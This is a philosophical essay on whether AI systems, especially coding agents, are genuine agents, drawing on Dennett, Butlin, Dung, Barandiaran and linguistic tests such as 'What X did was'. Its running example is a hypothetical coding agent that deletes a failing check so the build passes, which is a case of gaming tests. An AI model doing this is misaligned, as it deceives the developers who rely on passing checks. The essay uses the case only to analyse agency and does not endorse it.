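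Training explains where the tendency came from, and a sceptic may prefer this kind of explanation, which takes the design stance and is also available to the fictionalist. But to predict the agent's next command in an unfamiliar project, we also have to ask which files it has read, what it could learn from them and which of its options would produce a pass. In practice, asking these questions means taking the intentional stance, and training explains why that stance works.

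### List on explanatory need

Christian List, a philosopher at LMU Munich, treats this kind of explanatory gain as the test of agency. His definition of free will in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024) requires intentional agency, alternatives to choose from, and control over the resulting actions. An intentional agent pursues goals on the basis of beliefs and desires, but List counts any representation of how things are as a belief and any representation of a state to be achieved as a desire. His "intentional agency" is therefore closer to minimal agency than to the kind that interested Anscombe and Davidson.

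List holds that we should credit a system with choice only if doing so explains its behaviour better than an account without choice. This excludes the thermostat. He thinks it excludes even a chess program, because we could describe the program as a deterministic system in which each position on the board leads to exactly one next position.

The chess example is doubtful. There are more than 10<sup>40</sup> legal positions, so nobody could write out the list. Stated briefly, the rule is that the program picks the move its scoring function rates best, which brings back something very like a goal. List acknowledges this reply in a footnote.

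He accepts that a complex AI system may be an agent if explanations without goals are "practically infeasible". This seems to make agency depend on our limitations. A coding agent might then stop being an agent if engineers learned to predict it quickly from its internal calculations. McCarthy's argument has the same difficulty, since he said that we ascribe beliefs to make up for what we cannot find out or work out.

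List's account of control, which depends on what makes a difference to an action, gives a better answer. Suppose he raises his arm to vote "yes". He would not have raised it without that intention, and he still would have raised it if he had the same intention in slightly different circumstances. The exact state of his brain is too specific to explain the action in this way, because he would have raised his arm even if a few neurons had fired differently.

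The same may be true of the coding agent. It would probably still have deleted the check if some of the numbers in its calculations had been slightly different, but it might not have if it hadn't been working toward a passing build. If so, the goal explains the deletion better than the exact numbers do, even for someone who can calculate as fast as they like.

### What do language models believe and want?

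Dennett's approach to belief and desire is a form of interpretivism, also called interpretationism. In 2025, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied this view to what language models want. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) quote Goldstein and Lederman's definition that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has those beliefs and desires.

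Under the definition, we test beliefs and desires together. An agent that wants a working program will delete a check if it believes the check is faulty, so we cannot infer its desire from a single deletion. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives an example of a desire that shows in a series of actions. In a simulated town, a character controlled by a language model organised a Valentine's Day party. The paper argues that without that goal, little would connect the character's many conversations that day or explain why the party gradually took shape.

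Smolin and Wilder tested whether the belief half of such explanations predicts anything. They gave models 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment would produce the higher result. They used sixteen prompts for each case, asking in some how likely something was and in others for a decision, such as whether to vote a player out or accept a bet.

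They then used a model's answers to some of the prompts to infer a single number *z* between 0 and 1, which stood for its degree of belief, and predicted its other answers from that number. For yes-or-no decisions, their main formula was:

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of *z*

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The constants α and β describe how the model responds to a given prompt and stay the same across cases. When β is positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely, so the formula can't fit every set of answers.

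For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The predictions for these models remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder tested the formula on an area and a way of framing the decision that they had not used to fit it. Adding a second number for each case did not detectably improve the predictions. Less capable models were much harder to predict.

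In Dennett's terms, this is a real pattern, because one number captures much of the information in sixteen answers. A simple risk calculator could pass the same test, but only because its designers made all its outputs depend on one score. Nobody wrote such a rule into the language models. The result concerns belief more than desire, since many of the prompts specified which outcomes the model should aim for. It weakens the argument that language models are too incoherent to have beliefs, but it does not show that a coding agent has goals.

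Language models' beliefs are also less stable than people's. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts Dennett's approach but, like Congdon, points out that a change of context easily alters what a model seems to believe. A belief that predicts a model's answers in one conversation may therefore not predict them in the next. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's apparent beliefs can also change as it reasons about a problem. They suggest that it is sometimes better to ascribe beliefs to a particular run than to the underlying model.

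### Moving triangles

People ascribe goals very readily, which is a reason to distrust the practice. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved in and around a rectangle. When they asked 34 students to describe what happened, all but one described living beings, usually people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) recounts that viewers saw pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. Some psychologists think that evolution favoured this tendency because mistaking a bush for a predator is safer than the reverse.

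The film is a problem for Dennett even though he can reply that he is asking how well a description predicts, not how naturally it comes to us. "The large triangle is chasing the small one" is much shorter than a list of positions, so it describes a real pattern by his definition, yet nobody thinks the triangle wanted to catch anything.

The description fails to predict what would have happened in different circumstances. If someone had erased the small triangle from the film, the large one would have followed the same path. The animators planned the chase, so we would have to think about them to predict a new scene. Ascribing a goal to a system must therefore help us predict what it will do when circumstances change, not just summarise what it has done, and no one else's plan should explain the result better.

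Freire and colleagues argue that a chatbot's ability to keep up a coherent conversation doesn't justify our impression that it has a mind, since better performance might only make the illusion stronger. That is a fair objection to relying on impressions, but it has less force when a programmer locks a file and correctly predicts what the agent will do next.

### Block's table of answers

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a harder case, a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whenever someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would talk as intelligently as the people who wrote the conversations, but Block thought it had no intelligence of its own because it only looked things up.

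Dennett replied that no such machine could exist. If there are a million things a person might sensibly type at each turn, then after fourteen turns there are 10<sup>84</sup> possible sequences, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Anything that keeps up such a conversation must therefore work in some other way, so good behaviour remains excellent evidence of something more than looking up answers.

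Language models do not work like Block's machine. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) note that the models memorise some passages from their training data but can store only a limited amount, and that they produce text that is not in that data. A coding agent also works on projects that did not exist when its developers trained it, so nobody could have prepared its commands in advance.

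But Block was attacking a definition, so his example doesn't have to be possible to work. If a machine could behave in all the right ways without being intelligent, then intelligence is not the same thing as behaving in the right ways. Dennett's reply shows that we will never meet such a machine, but it doesn't show that the machine would be intelligent if we did. We can accept the behaviour as strong evidence of beliefs and goals without accepting his definition.

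### From useful to true

List suggests that the success of intentional explanations may indicate that a system is an agent without being what makes it one, just as a driving licence indicates that someone can drive but isn't what makes them able to. We believe in gravity because it explains how things move, and we can believe in a system's agency for the same kind of reason.

However, a useful description is not always true. Navigators can find their position accurately by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the earth, even though no such sphere exists.

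Dennett compares beliefs with centres of gravity. Peter Smith, one of his critics, calls centres of gravity useful fictions, while Dretske considers them real. Dennett thinks they are abstract objects that deserve to be taken seriously because they help us describe real forces. He contrasts them with "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but explains nothing.

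We can say that an object balances at its centre of gravity without supposing that there is a tiny weight there. But anyone who believed in the navigator's sphere would expect all the stars to be equally far away. So whether a useful description is true depends on what else it commits us to.

Saying that the coding agent was working toward a passing build means little more than that it would have adapted its methods to different circumstances. If the predictions in the first column of the table repeatedly came true, they would establish most of that claim, and calling it useful would be very close to calling it true. We claim much more if we say that the agent knew it was cheating, including that it had some grasp of what cheating is, and the same predictions would not establish that.

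We judge that a bee is looking for nectar largely from what it does when we move the flowers. Sceptics who accept this kind of evidence that bees do things need a reason to give it no weight for software.

Wong argues that we would withdraw our claim that a system is an agent if we looked inside and did not find a suitable organisation. If we discovered that a person in another office had typed all the coding agent's commands, we would still think that somebody wanted a passing build, but we would no longer think it was the program.

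Dennett can explain this example in his own terms because the discovery changes our predictions. We now expect the commands to stop when that person goes home. That reply works whenever the hidden facts would eventually show in behaviour, but not for a table of answers that never runs out, where Dennett can only repeat that no such table could exist.

Minimal agency also requires the whole system to guide the behaviour, and we can't always tell from outside whether it does. So Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine language models' internal representations as well as their dispositions to act. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* recommends starting with behaviour, because tools for reading a model's internal states, used alone, are unreliable guides to its beliefs and desires. The two approaches are compatible. A system's behaviour gives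 us a reason to think it has a goal, and examining its workings could strengthen or remove that reason.

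## What a system must be like inside to be an agent

Wong compares someone who judges agency from behaviour to a field biologist watching an unfamiliar species, and someone who judges it from inner organisation to a physiologist. The physiologist starts with clear cases of agents, finds out how they work and asks whether anything else works the same way. Philosophers who take this approach disagree about what agents have that volcanoes lack. On the classical view, as Wong describes it, agents must be able to act for reasons, and only human beings can. The accounts below require less, so bees could count as agents. On some of these accounts, it could be literally true that the coding agent deleted the check in order to get a passing build. On others, that claim would be false, however well it predicted what the agent did next.

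### Who does the guiding?

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that whether a movement is an action depends on what happens while it is under way, not on what caused it. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* contrasts this view with causal theories. On his account, a movement is purposive if something would correct it if it went off course, and it is an action if the creature itself guides it.

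Frankfurt needed the second condition because bodies are full of self-correcting mechanisms. When the light fades, a person's pupils widen by the right amount, but the person doesn't widen them. In another of Frankfurt's examples, a boy ties strings to a spider's legs and pulls them in the same pattern as when it walks. The legs move, but the spider isn't walking. The lecture notes *Mind and Reality* use spiders to challenge Davidson's view that intention is the mark of action, though they also question whether we can be sure that spiders have no intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places the spider's activity above involuntary behaviour and below intentional action, which is roughly where minimal agency lies.

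Guidance does not require constant correction. A driver coasting downhill, happy with the car's speed and direction, may do nothing, but he is still guiding the car if he is ready to brake. Similarly, a coding agent that gets everything right the first time may be guiding its work if it would have responded to a failed test. A programmer who watches the agent and is ready to stop it is guiding the work too, so guidance by a person doesn't rule out guidance by the agent.

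Nothing in the volcano, the detergent or the scarecrow corrects its effects. The sunflower and the thermostat do correct themselves, but Frankfurt's account doesn't make clear whether they are agents, because he never explained in general terms when guidance belongs to the whole system rather than only to a mechanism inside it.

In a 2009 definition that Wong quotes, Tyler Burge describes action as coordinated behaviour by the whole organism that comes from its "central behavioral capacities" and not purely from subsystems. Physiologists draw this line between the central and the peripheral nervous system. Burge applied a similar distinction to single-celled organisms, which have no nervous system but can still coordinate their parts. His definition explains why widening one's pupils is not an action. It probably excludes the sunflower, which bends because one side of its stem grows faster.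 It also excludes the thermostat, which has almost nothing to coordinate.

A coding agent has something like a centre, since the language model receives the results from every tool and produces the next command. If the model's command removed the check, the deletion came from that centre, whereas a deletion by a nightly clean-up script would be more like a reflex. Burge defined action for organisms, and a coding agent isn't one, but his point about coordination gives no reason why only organisms should qualify. Keeping that restriction would require a further argument.

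### Systems that keep themselves going

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde complain that most definitions of agency rely on words such as "goal" and "action" without explaining them. They propose three conditions meant to define agency without relying on unexplained terms.

The first requirement is individuality. A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a workplace only because somebody groups them together. If an agent also needed an observer to mark it off from its surroundings, that observer would need another, and so on without end. An agent must therefore mark itself off, as a cell does by building and repairing its own membrane.

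The second condition, interactional asymmetry, is that the system must be the active source of what passes between it and its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues found this hard to define. It can't be a matter of who supplies the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Nor can we always find it in statistics about which changes come first, because a person diving off a cliff falls in almost the same way as a person who slips. The diver differs in having changed the conditions of the interaction, which they express in three equations:

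dS/dt = F<sub>Q</sub>(S, E)

dE/dt = G<sub>Q</sub>(S, E)

Δp = H<sub>T</sub>(S)

S is the state of the agent and E the state of the environment. According to the first two equations, each changes in a way that depends on both, under a set of conditions Q. The third equation adds an asymmetry, since it has the agent change p, which stands for some of the conditions in Q, during some period T. For example, a diver who jumps changes her conditions from solid ground to free fall, and gravity then pulls her down.

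The third condition is normativity, which means the system must have norms of its own that it can fail to meet. Planets don't satisfy this condition, because they cannot fail to obey the laws of nature. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease meet the first two conditions but not the third, because they serve none of the person's norms. A kitten warmed by its mother meets the first and third but not the second, because the mother is the source of the warming. A bacterium swimming toward food meets all three. It will fall apart if it doesn't feed, so food is good for the bacterium itself and not merely by an observer's standards.

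Thermostats don't qualify as agents, because people decide where the device begins and ends and what counts as a malfunction. A sunflower probably does, since it is alive and regulates how much light it gets.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three conditions to language models. They find it unclear what the individual would be. It could be the text, the operations that transform the text or the hardware, but none of these produces or maintains itself. The standards a model learns to meet come from its developers, and its existence doesn't depend on meeting them. It also does nothing until a prompt arrives. Because it keeps no memory beyond the text fed back to it, they compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. They accept that tools and memory make a model less passive, but conclude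 that even models with these additions are automata. A model's output has the structure of purposeful behaviour because the model learned from texts that people wrote with purposes.

One of Barandiaran and Almendros's arguments works better against chatbots than against coding agents. They observe that a language model never "realizes" its mistakes unless someone prompts it to. But when a coding agent's test fails, the agent receives the result as text without the user doing anything, and its next command may be an attempt to fix the fault. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that the developers, not the agent, made failed tests matter. That brings the argument back to borrowed purposes and to how a system could come to have a goal of its own.

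### Goals that come from learning

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks for the answer in how a system learned. Like Barandiaran and colleagues, Butlin holds that an agent's activity must be able to go well or badly. This rules out glaciers but not hearts, which can perform their function well or badly. Hearts are not agents, so agency must require more than having a function. Butlin identifies this further requirement by comparing two ways of training a machine.

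In supervised learning, the machine takes an input, produces an output and then receives the correct answer. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned this way to sort pictures into a thousand categories. Its answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, the machine receives only a reward, and its output affects its next input. DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games, received the screen images and changes in its score. A move that earned nothing at the time could still be necessary for a high score later.

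To learn such moves, DQN estimates a quantity called Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each move, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the following difference:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new state and a′ is the best action available there. The number γ determines how much later rewards count. If a move earns nothing but leads to a state with good prospects, the difference is positive and the estimate for that move rises. Over many games, credit for a reward passes back to the earlier moves that made it possible.

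Butlin concludes that a system is an agent if it has learned to produce outputs because of what they lead to over a series of exchanges with its environment. AlexNet fails this test even though it meets Dretske's proposed conditions for action. Thermostats fail because they never learned anything. A language model trained only to predict the next word also fails. Its outputs become part of its input when people use it to write long texts, but during training its predictions did not affect its next input, so it could not learn to exploit such effects.

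Coding agents often have a stronger claim to agency, because developers who reward a model for passing builds after many steps are training it to choose steps for what they lead to. Sripada's *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* likewise treats this kind of learning as the basis for agency in artificial systems. Butlin doesn't think it matters that developers usually stop adjusting a model before they release it, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning.

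Butlin's test has the odd consequence that two systems can behave identically although only one of them is an agent. Suppose engineers record everything a trained agent does and use supervised learning to make a second system that behaves the same way. Butlin says that the second system is not an agent, because nothing in its own training was sensitive to what its outputs led to. A similar method is already in use. Barandiaran and Almendros describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek had a large model generate examples of good reasoning and then trained smaller models on them. If a company copied a coding agent entirely in this way, Butlin's test would imply that the original could delete a check in order to get a passing build, but that the copy could not act for that purpose even when it issued the same commands.

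Butlin looks at a system's history because AlexNet and DQN both do little reasoning when they respond, yet respond for very different reasons. That is a good argument for asking how a system learned, but the distinction doesn't help a programmer who wants to know what the copy will do when the file is locked. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) avoids this problem by defining agency in terms of a present ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions. A copy could have that ability if it acquired such a model from the examples.

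There is some evidence that language models look ahead. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets, and found that it internally picked out candidate rhymes, such as "rabbit", before it began the second line. When they suppressed its representation of that word, it wrote a different line that ended in another rhyme. Butlin had foreseen that models might learn to do something like this, but denied that it would be agency if they did it only to predict the next word better. The experiment also involved only a single line of verse, whereas a coding agent has to keep to its goal through hours of work. Still, it is direct evidence that a model can choose its next words with later ones in view, and a model trained by reinforcement learning on long tasks could use the same ability to choose commands.

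### What is up to the system?

Some philosophers would say that this still leaves out the individual. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), criticises the philosopher Luciano Floridi for defining agents so broadly that a person and an earthquake both qualify. If "agent" covers both, she argues, we might as well say "cause". She thinks a system is an agent if something can be "up to" it. Taylor had said that it is never up to acid whether it dissolves zinc, but he did not explain what would make something up to a system.

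Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, try to define agency without requiring life or consciousness. It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. On their account, what is up to an agent depends on its own learning and past actions, the ways it can interact with its surroundings, and the surroundings themselves, and its actions change all of these. An agent also starts with some goals and develops others. A capuchin monkey that learns to get food by cracking things open with a stone may then try the stone on objects it has never seen another monkey open. Knowing what kind of agent something is therefore lets us predict its behaviour only roughly.

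Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged that the language model agents of the time fell short of the definition. Coscientist, a system built around GPT-4, could search the web, read documentation, write code and run chemistry equipment, but it had a fixed set of four tools and kept nothing from one experiment to the next. In the simulated town where one character organised a Valentine's Day party, the characters did have memories that shaped their later plans, and they fitted the definition within the simulation. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil proposed combining such memories with tools that a system could adapt or write for itself, and expected someone to build such a system soon.

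By this standard, whether a coding agent counts as an agent depends on how people have set it up. It can often extend its abilities by writing a new script. If it also keeps notes from earlier projects and forms new goals based on them, it comes close to meeting the definition. If each task begins with a fresh copy of the same model, the copies have no individual histories beyond that task. But requiring a lasting history seems too strict. Someone who can no longer form new memories can still decide to make tea, and it is up to them whether to add milk.

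### Agency in degrees

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), argues that a plain yes or no leaves out too much, and describes systems along five dimensions instead:

- Goal-directedness is seeking out certain states in many kinds of situation and maintaining them when something interferes.
- Autonomy is the ability to start acting without someone else's prompting and, at higher levels, to rely on what one has learned.
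- Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help.
- Planning is choosing steps for what they make possible later, over longer or shorter periods.
- Intentionality is acting for reasons, which in Dung's account involves having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons.

A system with no goal-directedness is not an agent. At the lowest level of goal-directedness, Dung follows Dennett and asks only whether attributing goals helps us understand, predict or control the system. A chess program passes this test, but a pocket calculator doesn't. Higher levels depend on the system's inner workings. It must represent how valuable an outcome is separately from which actions lead to it. An animal acting from habit may go on pressing a lever for food that now makes it ill, but an animal with the higher kind of control will stop.

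Dung credits bare language models with the minimal goal of predicting text accurately. This is generous, because almost anything a model wrote would fit that goal. Without extra tools, a chatbot lacks autonomy and efficacy in Dung's sense, since it runs only when prompted and produces only text.

A coding agent changes files itself, though often under supervision, and training can teach it to plan, but it usually waits for someone to give it a task. A bee acts without being given a task, but it may not plan as far ahead. Dung says one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. On that definition, it may be that neither the bee nor the coding agent has more agency than the other.

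### Where the accounts disagree

None of these philosophers discusses all of the cases, and Frankfurt and Burge wrote long before coding agents existed, so many of the verdicts below come from applying a definition to a case its author did not consider.

| Account | Volcano, detergent, scarecrow | Sunflower | Thermostat | Bare language model | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | No | Unclear | Unclear | Doubtful | Probably |
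| Burge | No | Probably not | No | No | Only if it need not be an organism |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | No | Probably | No | No | No |
| Butlin | No | No | No | No | Yes, if rewarded for results over many steps |
| Dung | No | Minimally | Minimally, if at all | Minimally | Yes, to different degrees on different dimensions |
| Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil | No | No | No | No | Only with a history and new goals of its own |

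On all of these accounts, a volcano is not an agent, so they don't support the comparison in the sceptic's first premise when it is applied to coding agents. Even Barandiaran and Almendros, who deny that language models are agents, think that tools bring these models closer to being the source of what they do.

The difference between the last two columns comes from the loop and the training. The loop lets a model's next output correct its previous one, which is what Frankfurt and Dung require. Butlin's condition concerns training, so putting a bare model in a loop would not satisfy it.

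No current AI system makes and repairs itself as a cell does, or has to act to keep itself from falling apart. That matters only if Barandiaran and colleagues are right to require it of an agent.

### Does an agent have to be alive?

Barandiaran and colleagues take living cells as their model of an agent, but they say that anything with the same kind of organisation would qualify, even if it weren't alive. This organisation matters because it explains how something could have a goal that nobody gave it. A bacterium, for example, needs food whether or not anyone wants it to feed. Dennett's vending machine had no such goal.

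Dung objects that a definition of agency should not exclude artificial systems in advance, because we could not then use it to describe how they differ in agency. This will not persuade a sceptic, who may think there are no such differences. Dung argues more convincingly that if an AI system worked and behaved just as a human being does, it would be implausible to deny that it was an agent merely because it was made of different materials. But this counts only against requiring biological materials, not against requiring that an agent look after itself, since a system that matched a human being in every functional respect would presumably have to do that too.

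Bees are another problem for the requirement. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, so stinging does nothing to keep it alive, yet stinging seems as much something a bee does as gathering nectar. One could reply that the sting protects the colony, or that an agent's actions need to sustain it only as a rule. Either reply weakens the link between acting and keeping oneself alive. People also starve themselves for a cause. Barandiaran and Almendros allow for norms that go beyond survival by suggesting that a person is also a self-sustaining network of habits, from which new norms arise. If habits can give rise to norms, metabolism is no longer essential, and we can ask whether software could have a network that sustains itself in a similar way. They argue that present language models don't have one.

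The sceptics Wong describes have another reason to avoid this account, since it would probably make the sunflower an agent. They could turn to the philosopher Fulda, who argues that single-celled organisms are too adaptive to be mere machines but lack the open-ended responsiveness to reasons that thinking agents have. But this view also makes agency very common among living things, and the sceptics want to count bees as agents but not sunflowers.

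Butlin's account correctly counts bees as agents and sunflowers as non-agents, since bees learn which flowers are rewarding, but it also counts coding agents with the right training as agents. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's account also classifies bees and sunflowers correctly, but it excludes coding agents only until someone gives them memories and room to form new goals. Burge's account, which restricts agency to organisms, fits the sceptics' list best. The sceptics would still have to explain why central coordination makes a bee an agent but could never make a machine one.

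### Wong's two kinds of evidence

Because these accounts start from familiar agents, they may mistake a familiar way of working for a necessary one. Wong calls this chauvinism and says we would need reasons to think that other kinds of organisation cannot support agency. Relying on behaviour alone can lead us to see agency where there is none, since people see it even in moving triangles. Wong therefore proposes using evidence about both behaviour and internal organisation, and breaking down general abilities, such as conversation, into the more specific abilities that support them.

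Wong applied this to ChatGPT. It came close to passing the Turing test, and its training with rewards suggested that it had goals "in some sense". But researchers still doubted that it was an agent, partly, Wong thought, because it did poorly on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) and similar tests. An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Wong argued that in humans and higher animals, strong general abilities rest on strong specific ones. ChatGPT conversed well but did badly on the puzzles, so its conversation might not rest on the abilities that support ours.

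The evidence changed in December 2024. Within days of the journal accepting Wong's article, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 percent on a set of the original ARC puzzles, using a very large amount of computing time. Barandiaran and Almendros recount that such progress led to a harder version in March 2025 and another, focused on agents, in July. They reported in 2025 that people without special expertise did well on the new versions while models still struggled. Anyone who doubts AI agency on the basis of such puzzles needs current results, because low scores on earlier tests did not last.

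Scores on these puzzles can't settle whether a system is an agent. A bee would presumably solve none of them, and Wong grants that some animals act without advanced reasoning. The puzzles are better evidence about what Wong calls mental agency, the kind we exercise in thinking a problem through. If ChatGPT's failure to solve them was a reason to doubt that it had mental agency, later models' success is some reason to think that they have it. It isn't conclusive, since a system might solve the puzzles by methods quite unlike ours.

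Another reason Wong gave for doubt is that we don't understand how a model's architecture produces its abilities, and better scores don't change that. Studies like the one on rhyming couplets have begun to explain this, but they cover only small parts of what models do.

If the coding agent's behaviour suggests that it was working toward a passing build, we have more reason to attribute that goal to it once we learn that developers rewarded it for passing builds over many steps. If we looked inside and found that a script removed every file of a certain age, we would have a better explanation of the deletion and should stop attributing the goal to the program. We would not yet have a reason to stop if we found only that the program was organised quite unlike a nervous system.

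## Tests in the grammar and logic of what we say

The façon de parler objection also implies that people who describe what a coding agent does don't mean their words literally. We can check this, whatever goes on inside the agent, by looking at how people use the words. Linguists have tests for whether a sentence presents its subject as an agent or as a mere cause, and philosophers have tests for whether a speaker is using a figure of speech. Most of these tests involve adding to a sentence or rearranging it, then judging whether the result sounds normal, odd or plainly false. Any English speaker can check the verdicts below, and some are open to dispute.

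### "What the wind did"

Cruse (1973), in *Some thoughts on agentivity*, complained that linguists used "agentive" in incompatible ways. For instance, some counted the subject of "see" as an agent and others did not. The problem persists in Gawron's *Aspect, Roles, and Lexical Semantics* (2007), which defines an agent as the initiator of an action, capable of acting with volition, but gives "The magnet attracted the metal filings" as an example.

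Cruse's test is to rephrase a sentence as "What X did was ...". "John ran" passes, but "John knew the answer" fails, because people don't say "What John did was know the answer". Ježek (2025), in *Lexical vs. compositional Agency*, quotes two of Cruse's sentences that pass: "What the wind did was to blow the tree down" and "What the computer is doing is calculating the correlation coefficient". So linguists had noticed by 1973 that people talk about computers this way.

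According to *Agentivity Decomposition*, a formal reconstruction of Cruse's paper, a subject passes if it has at least one of four features. It may exercise its will, as in "John deliberately drifted downstream". It may exert force, like a bullet that smashes a collar-bone. It may get others to act by commanding them, like a warder who marches prisoners across a yard. Or it may use its own body's energy, as John does when he runs.

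All six of our cases pass the test. "What the volcano did was destroy the village" is a normal sentence, and so is "What the agent did was delete the check". The scarecrow passes too, although it has no will, gives no orders, uses no energy and exerts no force on the birds, which suggests that Cruse's list is too short. The programmer, who sets the agent to work by instructing it, is like the warder, who marches the prisoners while they do the walking.

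Ježek uses a companion test, "What happened to X was ...". "What happened to Luisa was that she polished the silverware" is odd because polishing isn't something that happens to the polisher. "What happened to the agent was that it deleted the check" is also odd, while "What happened to the agent was that it ran out of memory" is fine. But "What happened to the volcano was that it destroyed the village" is odd too. Both tests distinguish doing something from undergoing it, and a sceptic who no longer calls such talk figurative can accept that volcanoes do things.

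### Dowty's list

The linguist David Dowty gave up looking for a sharp line around agents. In 1991, as Levin (2019), in *On Dowty's 'Thematic Proto-roles and Argument Selection'*, explains, he listed properties that are typical of them:

- They take part in the event willingly.
- They are sentient or perceive something.
- They cause an event or a change in something else.
- They move in relation to something else.
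- They exist independently of the event.

Dowty asked which of these a verb requires of its subject in every use. "Assassinate" requires all of them. "See" requires that the subject perceives something, but not that it wills anything or causes a change. "Destroy" and "delete" seem to require only that the subject causes a change and exists independently. They require this of every subject, so "The engineer deleted the check" and "The agent deleted the check" score the same on Dowty's list.

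If we apply the list to the six things themselves, the volcano meets three of its criteria because it causes changes, its lava moves, and it existed before the eruption. The coding agent can meet more only by having perception or will. Dowty thought sentience came in degrees, mentioning computers and intelligent animals, but he held that only sentient things can have a will. His list has no entry for pursuing a goal without will or sentience, so it could miss a system with only minimal agency.

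Grammar also does not depend simply on how many of these properties a verb requires. Ma (2024), in *Agentivity, Causation and Intention in Passivisation*, asked 59 Mandarin speakers and 55 German speakers to rate passive sentences. On Ma's count, verbs of watching require three of the properties and verbs of seeing only one, but neither group rated the sentences with watching verbs significantly higher than those with seeing verbs.

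As in Hyman's example of Paul and the shed, listeners often assume an intention that the verb doesn't require. Rappaport Hovav and Levin (2024), in *Agentivity, animacy, prototypicality and specialized meaning*, point out that a speaker can cancel this assumption. Someone who says that activists toppled a statue can add "they did it by mistake" without contradiction, and "delete" allows the same addition.

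Waves can sweep a deck, but the wind can't sweep a floor, because "sweep the floor" has come to mean a routine human job done with a broom. Verbs that name such jobs often let us leave out the object, as in "Sam swept this morning". "The agent coded all afternoon" sounds normal too, but "The compiler coded all afternoon" sounds wrong, even though a compiler also produces code when it translates programs into machine instructions. English speakers already seem to use this sense of "code" for AI agents as well as people.

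### Purposes and reasons

We can also add a purpose to the sentence. "The volcano destroyed the village in order to clear the valley" is false unless volcanoes have plans, and "The detergent cleaned the stain in order to save the shirt" is odd. But "The sunflower turned in order to get more light" and "The thermostat turned the heating on in order to keep the room warm" both sound normal. Ježek sees no need to treat talk of a beaver cutting down a tree to build a dam as figurative if animals have intentions.

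A purpose clause doesn't always give the subject's own purpose. In "The valve opened to relieve the pressure," it gives the designers' purpose. But "The agent deleted the check to make the build pass, though nobody wanted it to delete anything" makes sense, and a programmer might say it.

Purpose clauses can also create an impression of agency. Dying is normally something that happens to a person, but Ježek cites a report of a young artist who "died to save" his sister from a bullet, which presents his death as something he did. Similarly, saying that an AI system deleted something "to make the build pass" may create an impression of agency even if the deletion had no purpose.

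People also explain what someone is doing by naming a larger activity it is part of. In *Naïve Rationalization* (2024), Schwenkler discusses examples such as "I'm breaking these eggs because I'm making an omelet". "The agent is reading the settings file because it's fixing the build" has the same form, but so does "The mountain is shaking because it's erupting", and the mountain has no reason for shaking. Schwenkler holds that an explanation like the one about the eggs is true only if the person knows what she is doing and why. If so, a programmer who explains the agent's behaviour this way, and means it as she would of a colleague, is crediting the agent with knowledge as well as a goal.

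### "Deliberately", "accidentally" and "reluctantly"

"The volcano deliberately destroyed the village" is false. Some programmers would assert "The agent deliberately deleted the check" and sceptics would deny it, but each side understands what the other is saying.

The word "deliberately" implies more than that the agent had a goal and the check disappeared. *The mental representation of causation explains Kraemer's puzzle* (Quillien, 2024) describes a woman, Joan, who wants to kill Bill. She pulls a lever that opens one of ten boxes at random, and it happens to open box eight, the only one that contains poison. People tend to say that Joan intentionally killed Bill but not that she intentionally opened box eight. Quillien's explanation is that Bill died because Joan wanted him dead, whereas box eight opened by chance and not because she wanted that box. By this standard, the agent deliberately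 deleted the check only if its wanting the check gone helped cause the deletion.

"Accidentally" is a more surprising test. "The volcano accidentally destroyed the village" is as strange as the version with "deliberately", because the volcano wasn't aiming at anything else. Ježek quotes the linguist Seppo Kittilä, who observes that nobody eats or drinks completely by accident. A child who accidentally drinks detergent intends to drink something and is wrong only about what it is. Similarly, "The agent accidentally deleted the user's notes while clearing out old files" describes the agent as making a mistake while carrying out a task. The test isn't perfect, since we also say that a vase fell accidentally, meaning only that no one intended it.

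"Reluctantly" requires more of its subject because it implies a conflict of feeling. A person may delete a colleague's work reluctantly, but "The agent reluctantly deleted the check" sounds like a joke. Programmers who readily talk about an agent's goals may have no idea what in the log would count as such a conflict.

### "Tried to" and "instead"

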